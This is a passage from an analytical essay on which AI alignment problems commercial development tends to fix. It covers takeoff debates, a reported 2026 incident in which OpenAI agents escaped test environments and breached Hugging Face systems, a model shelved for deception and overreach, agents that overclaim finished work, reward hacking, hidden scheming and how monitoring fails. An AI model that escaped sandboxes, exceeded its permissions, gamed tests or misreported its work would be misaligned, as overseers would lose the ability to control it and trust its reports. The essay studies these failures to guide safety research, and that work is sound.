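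Wentworth concludes from this that a slow takeoff makes alignment much easier only if there are no fatal problems that people would still miss with more time. He thinks it would take a miracle for there to be none. For example, if there are ten potentially fatal problems and each independently has a 90% chance of becoming visible in time, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%. He also thinks more years of trial and error wouldn't help much, because the problems it can reveal show up quickly.

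One commenter replied that extra time is worth having if there is *some* chance it will reveal the last fatal problem. The commenter said researchers could use the time to demonstrate problems to sceptical colleagues, try out solutions on fairly powerful systems, and get help from those systems. Wentworth answered that demonstrations and trials work only for problems whose effects people can see. He also expects AI to become good at the hard parts of alignment research at about the same time as it becomes good at AI research in general, when the takeoff will be nearly over. The commenter thought AI might automate half of both kinds of research well before that, and that a leading company might choose to devote its AI's effort to alignment.

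The commenter is right that Wentworth's argument makes extra time worthless only if disaster is certain without some other kind of progress. But the argument still matters for choosing a project even if extra time has some value. If companies mostly fix the problems users can see, a safety researcher should look for the ones users can't see, which is close to Shlegeris's advice. Wentworth favours mathematical tools for understanding what happens inside an AI system, since these wouldn't depend on anyone noticing a failure first.

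Someone who measures the right thing may detect a problem that users can't see. A buyer might not notice the leak from an air conditioner, but an engineer with a thermometer in the next room would. In the AI Impacts interview, Shah expected this kind of measurement to get easier for AI because more capable systems would use concepts closer to human ones. Researchers might then find, for example, a part of a network that responds when one person is deceiving another. He called this prediction an intuition he couldn't yet argue for properly.

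### Lasting fixes and temporary ones

In his summary of the interviews, Shah wrote that his biggest disagreement with more pessimistic researchers was about takeoff, which he thought was much more likely to be gradual than sudden. Another likely source of disagreement was the last step of the sequence. He expected the machine learning community to actually solve problems, while others expected "a bandaid fix that doesn't scale". He didn't know why their intuitions differed. The pessimists he had in mind were mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers thought alignment was so hard that trial and error would produce solutions that only appear to work.

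Donald Hobson, a frequent commenter on these debates, argues that patches made for one system won't carry over to later ones. Suppose an AI agent cheats on a programming test by opening a file that contains the answers. The developer can move the file so that the agent's score reflects its programming ability again. But a stronger agent may find the file in its new place, or get the answers some other way, because moving the file doesn't make agents less willing to cheat.

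In a comment on Shah's summary, Hobson described a culture of testing hundreds of things in a lab until one works. Hobson wrote that this is fine until the AI can break out of the lab, or can tell that it is being tested and behaves well until its release. Someone replied that this assumes a sudden jump in ability, whereas Shah was talking about a gradual takeoff. The reply makes sense if a weaker system would make a clumsy attempt to escape first, but it is less reassuring if the developer then blocks only the route that system used.

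Another commenter gave an example from image generation. Until about 2014, researchers mainly judged image models by how well they accounted for the full range of pictures in the data. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) did badly by this measure but made much more compelling pictures, so researchers adopted new measures that suited them. People were slow to realise how much GANs were leaving out, including whole classes of images. Most later attempts to correct this felt like hacks to the commenter, and a large gap remained. The commenter worried that developers would similarly patch safety problems just enough to make further progress in capabilities look justified.

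According to a reply in the same discussion, researchers behave like this only when the results don't immediately matter. Somebody who wants a few beautiful pictures may not care that the model never draws certain things. The reply suggested that whether people ignore a problem depends on how bad it would be and how strong the evidence for it is. Existing problems with AI are mostly tolerable, and it isn't yet obvious that the catastrophic ones are real. If they are, the evidence should improve and people should take them more seriously.

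This is a reasonable argument that developers will want to fix serious problems, but it doesn't show that they will be able to tell a lasting fix from a temporary one. Researchers who tried to repair GANs could go back to the old measure and see that a gap remained, but nobody can test a safety fix on a model that doesn't exist yet.

Even experts change their minds about which measures will keep working as models get stronger. Shah told Wiblin that two or three years earlier, people liked the idea of adding alignment research to a model's training data so that the model could help with such research later. By December 2025 the prevailing opinion was nearly the opposite, because the material might give a stronger model the idea of acting like a malicious AI, and might teach a misaligned one how developers planned to control it.

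### What OpenAI did after the July 2026 incident

In 2019 Shah and Christiano both said that learning how AI institutions handle problems could change their views. Bergal suggested looking in particular for cases where people in technology fixed a problem against their short-term financial interest, and by 2026 there was more evidence to examine.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen early signs in late May, including agents using the internet without permission. But the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. Staff closed the routes they knew about and restarted the tests, but the agents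 found new routes within days. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover what had happened, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

The problem was visible, but the people with the authority to stop it took about eight weeks to understand it. Wentworth's argument about hidden problems doesn't explain that delay, since an organisation can miss something that one of its teams has already seen. Hobson's argument fits the July repair well, because the repair removed particular routes out of the test environment but left the agents as willing as before to look for others.

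OpenAI also protected its products better than its internal tests. In an evaluation it built after the incident, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. The company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach if it had been running on the July tests. OpenAI concentrated its protections on the products its customers used, as one would expect of a company that fixes problems for commercial reasons, and the serious failure happened in internal tests, which didn't involve customers.

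On August 18 OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had also separated risky work more strictly from the internet and now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

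*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety, and that outside experts put the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million. But OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had separately concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks, and its safety policy committed it to pausing in that case, so we can't tell how much it would have done in response to the attack alone.

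OpenAI had major changes in place only about a month after the July 19 alert, partly because it already had many of the methods. For example, it had been monitoring the work it considered riskiest, and it extended that monitoring to more of its research. In the lead-time illustration, this is like skipping most of the 18 months of research. The episode is good evidence that a company can quickly apply a known safeguard after a public failure, but we can't infer from it how the same company would handle a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

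Most of the security changes also limit bad behaviour without removing its cause. Monitoring relies partly on a model's written reasoning, but Forlini notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found this reasoning doesn't always reveal the model's goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce that risk.

OpenAI is also trying to change the behaviour itself. Its August 26 account describes training that rewards models for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken or impossible, and teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Further training is meant to keep them within their original task and permissions during long jobs. These measures are better candidates for a lasting fix. OpenAI says it has also set clearer rules for when staff must report a concern and who can stop a run, which addresses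 the failure to act on what the internal team saw in May.

None of this directly tests Shah's original claim, because the AI safety field hasn't vanished. OpenAI employs safety researchers, and two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, did their own investigation of the incident. The incident does show that having conscientious people inside a company isn't enough if the warning doesn't reach someone who can act on it.

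### A cancelled model and its replacement

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was too deceptive and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), it did worse than the previous model on a test of staying within its authorised task and a test of reporting what it had done.

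OpenAI had said in August that the behaviours it was training for included staying within the task. GPT-6.1 Astra's poor results show that this behaviour can get worse from one model to the next while a company is working on it. They don't prove that the training doesn't work, because the model may have been too far along in development to benefit much.

Shah had told Wiblin to expect something like this. He thinks capabilities improve fairly smoothly, but that a model's tendency to misbehave can change a lot between versions because it depends on details of late training. So Google DeepMind tests for present-day harms, such as inciting violence, before every launch, and holds a model back if the results are bad enough. In OpenAI's case, tests caught the problem before customers did, which is clear evidence that developers notice such problems.

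OpenAI also gave up a model that was expected to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But it had released three other new models that same month, including GPT-6 Astra, so it still had a recent flagship to sell. And customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. Commercial self-interest could explain much of the decision, so this isn't quite the case Bergal was looking for, in which a company fixes a fault at the expense of its profits.

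OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*. That was at most about two months after it cancelled Astra's predecessor. The quick release suggests OpenAI found some way to meet its own standard, but we can't tell from the dates whether it removed the cause of the deception or only improved the test scores. Finding out requires comparing how successive models behave in different kinds of tests.

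OpenAI wrote that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the September decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. This matters for forecasting as well as policy, because a company that holds back a model voluntarily might decide differently under new leadership or when a competitor is ahead.

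OpenAI agrees to some extent. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on the day it confirmed the cancellation, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI says it is working towards the full safety cases used in other industries, and admits that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

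### Why known fixes still wait

In 2019 Shah mainly defended the claim that AI researchers would want to solve problems and would succeed. By December 2025 he was running a safety team and worried more about deployment. He told Wiblin that Google DeepMind could do "many, many, many things" to improve safety, but only a few at a time, because engineers have to check each change to Gemini for side effects on its other requirements.

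Even a fix that everyone agrees on may therefore have to wait. Suppose a team can get four safety changes a year into a model and has twelve good ones ready. The last one goes in at the end of the third year, when the model it was designed for may be several generations old. Hiring more researchers would only make the queue longer. Shah says his team increasingly needs people who will implement the obvious measure, more than people who want to find the ideal one and write a paper about it.

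He doesn't think Google DeepMind is indifferent. It has had a safety team since before he joined, and it didn't have to pay for one. But he advises outsiders to treat AI companies as if they were apathetic, because everyone is busy. He says anyone who wants a change should spell out exactly what the company needs to do and why that won't harm its other priorities.

This may also explain part of the disagreement over lasting fixes. A filter is quicker to update than the model, so a conscientious engineer who has to deal with a problem this week will often choose the filter, even if they know that retraining would be better. If retraining then has to compete with dozens of other changes, the temporary fix can stay in place for a long time without anyone having decided that it was good enough.

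### Anthropic's six-week delay

The OpenAI decisions followed an attack and a set of bad test results. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay that no incident had prompted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to January to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

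Of these cases, this is the clearest example of a company accepting a delay before a failure forced it to. It is evidence against the most cynical view, that developers act on safety only after public embarrassment. It doesn't yet show that they find lasting fixes, because nobody can judge the work done during the delay until the next model exists.

The delay also gives little extra time to people outside Anthropic, including researchers working on problems that the company won't fix. Anthropic's own staff get at least six more weeks to prepare for the next model, but in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and the delay doesn't bind its competitors. Pachocki had made a related point in August, when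 he told reporters that companies and countries need tools for coordinating the pace of development.

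## How to sort problems by their chance of being fixed without dedicated safety work

The same company can fix one problem within weeks and leave another for years, so a forecast has to start from the features of the problem. Someone choosing a project can turn the steps between a first failure and a lasting fix into six questions:

1. Does the problem appear in systems weaker than the dangerous ones?
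2. Can users or developers see it?
3. Does the developer bear the cost?
4. Is there a quick test of whether a fix worked?
5. Does the fix improve the product?
6. Will the fix hold for stronger systems?

These questions work best if "by default" means that companies solve a problem because it is profitable. They also assume a gradual takeoff. In a fast takeoff, the answer to the first question is usually no, and the other questions hardly matter.

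### Why each question matters

Developers learn from failures they survive, so ordinary development is more likely to fix a problem that shows up in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. Some problems may stay hidden in those systems. For example, an AI system with the goal of seizing power has no reason to try until it has a decent chance of succeeding, so a weaker system with the same goal may look cooperative. Researchers can still study the flaw in model organisms, which are AI models deliberately built to show it. But *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found only one paper on model organisms among 80 on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

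In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, distinguishes problems that are legible to company leaders and policymakers from those that are not. A problem is legible if they understand it well enough that they probably won't release a system, or allow its release, while the problem looks unsolved. Dai's examples include a model that helps terrorists build bioweapons on request. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well release the system anyway. One reader suggested four reasons a problem might be illegible: it affects only future systems, it takes a long chain of reasoning to understand, it conflicts with a mistaken assumption about existing systems, or it is emotionally or politically inconvenient.

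Even an expert can miss a problem in work that is hard to check. Ryan Greenblatt reports in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that AI agents often skip the harder parts of a large task, claim to have finished and write up the result persuasively. When Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones, to reproduce a published study and try some further tests, it often left out substantial parts without mentioning this. A second AI system asked to review such work sometimes accepted the write-up, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told it exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

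A visible problem can also persist because the harm falls on people other than the developer. Suppose trading agents from two companies react to each other and crash a market. Each agent did what its developer intended, and neither developer loses much. *Mapping Technical Safety Research* found no papers on the safety of interactions between AI systems. It also didn't expect much change in the incentives that could make companies care, which it lists as reputation, regulation and the usefulness of their products. A law that held developers liable for such crashes would change the answer to the third question, so that question is worth asking again when the law changes.

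Engineers progress fastest when they can try a change and soon see whether it worked. Cryptographers often have no conclusive test. AES, a standard encryption method, is widely considered secure, but nobody knows how to prove it. In a discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* (Leike, 2022), a commenter guessed that designing AES took about a tenth as much effort as learning to recognise a good cipher, for example by discovering the attacks it has to withstand. Another commenter thought that recognising a good cipher was still clearly easier than inventing one. A plan for aligning a vastly superhuman AI is even harder to evaluate than AES, because researchers don't yet agree on what a good plan looks like.

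The fifth question matters because safety changes compete with everything else engineers could do to a model. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* gives the example of interpretability tools, which help people understand what happens inside an AI system. A company that sells these tools has a commercial reason to make their output truthful. But a strict filter on biology questions turns away some legitimate researchers who would pay for answers. A company may still build the filter to avoid a scandal or comply with the law, but it has a reason to make it no stricter than necessary.

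Hobson's worry about patches prompts the sixth question. Suppose a company has staff check an agent's reports and penalise false ones. If a stronger agent makes false claims that the staff miss, the same training rewards those claims. A fix could even fail within a single model. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), a system that initially wants only to score well could develop more ambitious goals while in use, for instance through text shared among its copies. Good behaviour at release would then be weak evidence about its behaviour months later.

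The number of yeses is a poor guide, because a single "no" can be enough to leave a problem unfixed. A problem that nobody can see will probably stay unfixed even if fixing it would be quick and profitable. Without a quick test, a company can try hard and still fail. A problem whose only "no" is to the sixth question is especially easy to misjudge, because it seems to shrink with every new model until the fix stops working.

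### The questions applied to nine problems

The six answers in each row are judgements made by applying the questions. Where the last column names someone, the forecast follows that person's view. "Questions only" means the forecast isn't based on a named person's view.

| Problem | Appears early? | Visible? | Developer pays? | Quick test? | Better product? | Fix holds? | Forecast | Whose forecast |
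|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following ordinary instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | While people can judge results | Mostly fixed | Questions only |
| Sample-efficient human feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Fixed | Shlegeris |
| False statements | Yes | If checkable | Partly | If checkable | Mostly | Unclear | Partly fixed | Questions only |
| Flattery of users | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Not always | Unclear | Extreme cases fixed | Questions only |
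| Reward hacking on checkable tasks | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Obvious forms fixed | Greenblatt |
| Misuse filters | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Patched repeatedly | Questions only |
| Oversight of work people cannot check | Partly | Poorly | Partly | No | Yes | Unclear | Late and incomplete | Shlegeris and Greenblatt |
| Deceptive behaviour that appears only in strong systems | No | No | Too late | No | No | Unclear | Not fixed | Questions only |
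| Problems of values and governance | Partly | Rarely | Rarely | No | Rarely | Unclear | Mostly not fixed | Dai |

### Instructions, feedback and false statements

RLHF already made models good at following short, clear requests. The first row is contested for long, vague tasks like those in Greenblatt's experiments. In April 2026 Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that, within a year, the problems in the post would be greatly reduced or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI for comparably difficult work, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. Greenblatt was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work.

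These forecasts rest mainly on one expert's use of two Anthropic models for unusually hard tasks, so the problems are probably rarer in ordinary use. But in a comment on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" objected to the post's mood rather than its particular claims. People seem to disagree more about how alarming the models' behavior is than about the behavior itself.

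Sample-efficient feedback means teaching a model what people want with fewer human judgements. In the comments on the 2022 post, Shlegeris gave this as an example of a problem industry would solve. The answers to the questions support that forecast. Suppose a company pays $5 each for 100,000 expert ratings. A method that needs half as many saves $250,000 each time the company collects ratings, and engineers can test it by comparing a model trained on all the ratings with one trained on half of them.

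The number of papers in a category can be misleading evidence of which problems companies will solve. *Mapping Technical Safety Research* put 39% of the 80 papers in a category called "enhancing human feedback", far more than in any other. This category also includes debate, amplification and experiments in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, so it combines a problem that Shlegeris expected companies to solve with one he expected them to put off. A funder who looked only at the total could conclude that both were well covered.

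False statements also need to be split up, because some are easier to check than others. If a chatbot invents a legal case, a lawyer can look it up, and the developer may lose a customer. But few users will find out that a confident account of why a company failed is wrong, and some may prefer it to an honest "nobody knows". Better models will make fewer mistakes because they know more, but they won't necessarily report their own uncertainty or admit what they have left undone. Only 3 of the 80 papers were mainly about getting AI systems to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately.

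Flattery is harder still, because the users best placed to complain about it enjoy it. If users rate agreeable answers more highly, training on their ratings makes the problem worse, and a less flattering model may look like a worse product. Companies will probably deal with flattery that looks absurd or dangerous to outsiders, because their reputation suffers when such cases reach the news. Greenblatt, for example, describes people who come to believe, after long conversations with a chatbot, that they have made an important discovery when they have produced nonsense. Companies have much less reason to remove mild flattery, such as making a business plan sound slightly better than it is.

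### Reward hacking and misuse filters

Reward hacking means scoring well on a test or training measure without doing the intended task. Reward hacking on checkable tasks annoys paying customers and hinders the use of AI for AI research. Redwood Research's post therefore predicts that reward hacking that is easy to notice and measure will decline reasonably quickly without dedicated safety work. It is less clear whether the decline will last, and Greenblatt gives two reasons to worry that it won't.

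A company keeps the training methods that produce well-behaved products. This favours models that no longer cheat, but it also favours models that still game their training and then behave well for customers. Complaints would fall with either kind of model. A model hiding long-term goals could be the second kind.

The other concerns a likely remedy, which is to train models on real customers' tasks, where companies want good behaviour. Greenblatt thinks companies are fairly likely to do this, or at least to use tasks modelled on real ones. This training might remove a lot of sloppy work and obvious cheating. But a model trained on long projects with delayed rewards could also learn to care about what people conclude weeks later, and to tamper with whatever might expose it. So the row combines a fairly confident forecast about what customers will notice with an uncertain one about what the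 models will have learned.

Misuse filters are meant to stop people from using a model to do harm, and leaders understand the need for them. But attackers adapt, so an engineer can quickly check whether a filter stops every known trick, but not whether it will stop future ones. Scandals and lawsuits do some harm to the developer, while most of the harm falls on others.

Fixes can be slow even when the failure is obvious. A teacher who commented on Dai's legibility post used to ask Microsoft's image generator in class for menthol cigarette advertisements aimed at toddlers. It complied for years before it began to refuse. This is only one anecdote, but it is consistent with developers being slow to fix obvious problems that do them little harm. They have far more to lose if their filters against bioweapons fail.

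Several other readers doubted that leaders hold back systems with obvious problems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Dai replied that the argument could be restricted to problems that are likely to stop a release. This is sensible, but it makes legibility harder to use for forecasting, because forecasters must first work out which problems those are.

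### Oversight of work people cannot check

Shlegeris expected industry to procrastinate on overseeing AI systems that do tasks too hard for people to judge. Companies have had little reason to hurry. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) argues that the difficulty begins when a system is smarter than its overseers, because they can no longer be certain whether it did something wrong. Hubinger thought models hadn't really reached that stage by November 2025. *Mapping Technical Safety Research* noted in 2024 that debate and amplification were too undeveloped to help existing products, so they did little for a company's reputation.

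In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett is more optimistic because judging work is usually easier than doing it. If people can reliably judge a system slightly smarter than they are, they can train it to behave well and then use it to help align the next one. He thinks this might work at every later level of intelligence.

The same question came up in the discussion of a post by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. Leike proposed building AI good enough to help invent better alignment methods, without trying to solve the whole problem first. One critic objected that developers who select proposals that look promising to a reviewer will also select ones that fool the reviewer.

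Another commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would strike a reviewer as promising alignment proposals, and 2¹⁰⁰ of these would work. If an AI picks a promising proposal without regard to whether it works, the chance of success is about one in 10³⁰. A longer review would eliminate more of the bad proposals, but the commenter guessed that 2¹⁵⁰ would still convince Christiano after five years of thought, which improves the odds only to about one in 10¹⁵.

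Someone replied that the same calculation applies to people. Most of the persuasive documents a human could write are wrong too, yet human researchers sometimes make progress. The critic answered that people can examine their own reasoning as well as the finished document, whereas an AI could make up a convincing chain of reasoning after the fact. I think the calculation shows that selecting for persuasiveness isn't enough, but not how hard it is to select for truth as well, which is what Barnett and Hubinger disagree about.

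Leike accepted part of the objection. Reviewers can reject many good proposals without much harm, because an AI can produce more, but they must not accept bad ones. He thought people would probably not manage this unaided, and was more hopeful about reviewers who use AI to find flaws. In the same discussion, Christiano said that AI help with alignment was a significant part of his optimism and a major reason his own work might turn out not to matter. He still thought people should do a lot of alignment research themselves, partly because it would help them recognise good work from an AI.

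Greenblatt has tried something like Leike's remedy on a small scale, using a mixture of special instructions and AI reviewers, designed for the particular failures. This solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one. Designing it took human judgement, and Greenblatt expects a general-purpose version to do worse.

Companies will need to deal with some of this before AI can fully automate AI research. How much that helps with safety depends on the method:

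- If they collect better training data for tasks in AI research that are fairly easy to check, performance on hard safety questions may barely improve.
- If they choose measures that are easy to check and get AI to optimise those, hard safety questions benefit even less.
- If they develop ways to oversee tasks on which experts mostly agree, some safety research gets easier, but not enough to leave all of it to AI.
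- If they find general methods that make good behaviour carry over from easy tasks to hard ones, they may solve most of the problem, provided the models aren't secretly working against them.

Greenblatt concludes that commercial incentives might help a good deal but won't solve the problem. A safety researcher interested in oversight should therefore concentrate on the questions whose answers are hardest to check, such as how to align systems far smarter than people. Making coding agents less sloppy is also useful, but it's close to what companies will do for their customers.

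### Two kinds of slow takeoff

The chance that ordinary development will fix deception depends on when deception first appears. Greenblatt has described two slow takeoffs that differ in this respect. In one, AI systems that misbehave in pursuit of their own goals annoy customers early on. An agent might keep a project running after its user has cancelled it. In the other, the misbehaviour stays hidden until late.

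Both takeoffs could last ten years and look the same in growth statistics. If misbehaviour appears early, customers complain and companies have a commercial reason to study the cause. This resembles Shah's expectation that somebody will catch a weaker system hiding something first. If the misbehaviour stays hidden, customers don't complain during those ten years, and the table's "not fixed" applies. A slow takeoff therefore isn't enough to justify leaving deception to industry.

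A hidden problem can look like no problem at all. In 2026 Greenblatt named several possible futures. In "Lurkville", AI systems hide their goals and wait for a better opportunity, and nobody has caught them. In "Easyland", they aren't scheming and alignment goes well. The two look the same, but we could tell them apart if we were confident that the systems weren't capable enough to scheme without getting caught.

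In April 2026 Greenblatt thought scheming was less likely than it might have been, because models didn't yet use reasoning that people can't read, or large shared memories that people can't inspect. But Greenblatt expected models to start using at least one of these before AI fully automated AI research. Good behaviour before such a change would then be weaker evidence of how later systems would behave.

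### Dai's list and problems of values

The last row of the table covers problems that would remain even if an AI did exactly what its developer wanted. Dai collected many of them in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), along with some difficulties in getting AI to do what people want:

- Philosophical problems include how an agent should make decisions, what could make a moral claim true, and how to tell whether philosophical reasoning is going well.
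- Problems with particular proposals concern utilitarianism, "provable" safety, amplification and corrigibility (designing AI so that people can correct it), among others.
- Problems between humans and AI include conflicts over values, competition for status, manipulation by AI, and the risk that power gained through AI will corrupt people.
- Strategic problems include the difficulty of winning an AI race while being careful, the concentration of wealth and power after AGI, and people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good.

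Almost no customers will leave because a model has the wrong theory of ethics, and there is no quick test for the right one. Dai thinks such problems are likely to be neglected because researchers and funders, like company leaders, often don't recognise them. Dai values making these problems legible almost as highly as solving them. Dai also argues that work on legible problems can do harm by bringing forward the release of dangerous systems, which is a separate reason to avoid it.

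Some readers thought many of these problems were neglected for good reason. One argued that most of the philosophical ones could wait until after AGI if people could still correct it, but acknowledged that somebody would have to decide when to correct it and that public pressure might turn right answers into wrong ones. A commenter on the *Problems I've tried to legibilize* list suggested that the longer a problem circulates without anyone explaining how it would lead to catastrophe, the more likely it is to be harmless. This is a useful check on obscure worries, but it works less well for a gradual change in people's values, which could do great damage without any single event that looks like a catastrophe.

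AI might also solve the philosophical problems itself. *Can AI do philosophy?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several reasons for optimism. Philosophy needs no laboratory, so it could advance quickly. Superintelligent systems could find ways to build AI that is good at philosophy, and AI can presumably imitate whatever lets humans understand philosophical questions. AI might even become philosophically competent without special effort. If so, some of the problems on Dai's list would be solved by default, though for reasons the six questions don't cover.

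Another commenter doubted that solutions would help, because companies would ignore whatever wasn't profitable. The commenter argued that an AI aligned with people's interests would refuse to put many of them out of work or fill the internet with worthless text, so companies have to build AI that is misaligned in these respects. Someone replied that AI company leaders would gladly accept a solution to loss of control, much as Shah had argued in 2019. Both could be right about different problems, because the people who run AI companies have more to fear from a takeover than from mass unemployment, which mostly threatens others.

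Forethought's researchers use a broader test than commercial incentives. They argue that a slower takeoff gives institutions more warning and more help from AI, which helps most with challenges that nearly everyone would want to solve if they foresaw them. They tentatively rank the challenges, from most to least helped by a slow takeoff, as catastrophic risks, concentration of power, threats to society's ability to work out what is true, and corruption of human values.

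Because this ranking includes governments, a problem can rank high even if it fails the commercial questions. An AI company would suffer only a small part of the harm from an engineered pandemic, but every government wants to prevent one. Concentration of power seems to rank too high at second. Most people would oppose it, but a group about to gain control wants it and may be able to stop the others from acting. Corruption of values understandably ranks last, because people whose values have changed may not want them changed back. A funder who expects a slow takeoff could start at the bottom of Forethought's ranking, with the problems that more time alone is least likely to solve.

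## What tests of successive models show about which problems shrink

If ordinary development solves an alignment problem, the problem should shrink from one model to the next. Researchers have checked this by comparing many models of different ability and by giving successive generations the same test. Several failures have become much rarer. It is hard to tell why, because companies' safety staff worked directly on many of them. It is even harder to tell whether the improvement will last, because newer models often identify situations as possible tests.

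### Which safety scores rise with ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how many safety benchmarks mostly measure a model's capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single score for general ability. They took the models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense, and rescaled them so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that varied most between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results, because a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

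Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the more capable of any two models always had the better safety score, −100% means it always had the worse one, and 0% means no overall tendency. The ordinary benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with ability is hard to distinguish from another test of ability. The researchers counted any correlation below 40% as low.

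| What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---:|
| Recognises wrongdoing in everyday situations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that an AI judge rates highly (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Gives answers that users prefer (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
| Treats groups alike in decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Is as confident as it should be (calibration error, compared with accuracy) | 20.1% |
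| Resists jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round its refusals (three attack methods) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Behaves ethically in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

More capable models were better at recognising wrongdoing, but they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they had more dangerous knowledge. The last result is almost true by definition, since a model that knows more biology will usually know more of the dangerous parts.

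Repeating common misconceptions, which TruthfulQA measures, is the closest example of a problem that shrinks even if nobody works on it for safety reasons. Developers trained bigger models on more text to make better products, and the models repeated fewer misconceptions as a result. This fits the forecast that false statements become rarer where people can check them.

How a test is scored can matter as much as what it tests. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error. If a model gives every answer a confidence of c and is right a fraction p of the time, its Brier score is (p − c)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. The first term measures calibration, and the second depends only on accuracy.

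Suppose one model is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to each answer. Its Brier score is 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. Another model is right 95% of the time but assigns only 85% confidence, so it scores 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06. The second model gets a much better score because it is more accurate, even though the first is perfectly calibrated. Somebody who used Brier scores to compare the calibration of successive models would wrongly conclude that ordinary development was fixing it.

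Scalable oversight has a similar measurement problem. Scores on GPQA and QuALITY, two datasets researchers often use in oversight experiments, had correlations with ability of 77.7% and 88.8%. GPQA has very hard science questions and QuALITY has questions about long passages, so a more capable model answers more of them correctly. The scores don't measure whether people could supervise a model whose answers nobody knows how to check.

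### What a high correlation leaves open

Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to shift from properties that improve with ability to problems that will remain or get worse as models grow. This is close to Shlegeris's rule, but easier to apply because anyone can calculate the correlation between a property and ability. They caution that the benchmark has to capture the property people care about. ETHICS, for example, tests whether a model can identify wrongdoing, and a model could get full marks but still do wrong when it has something to gain.

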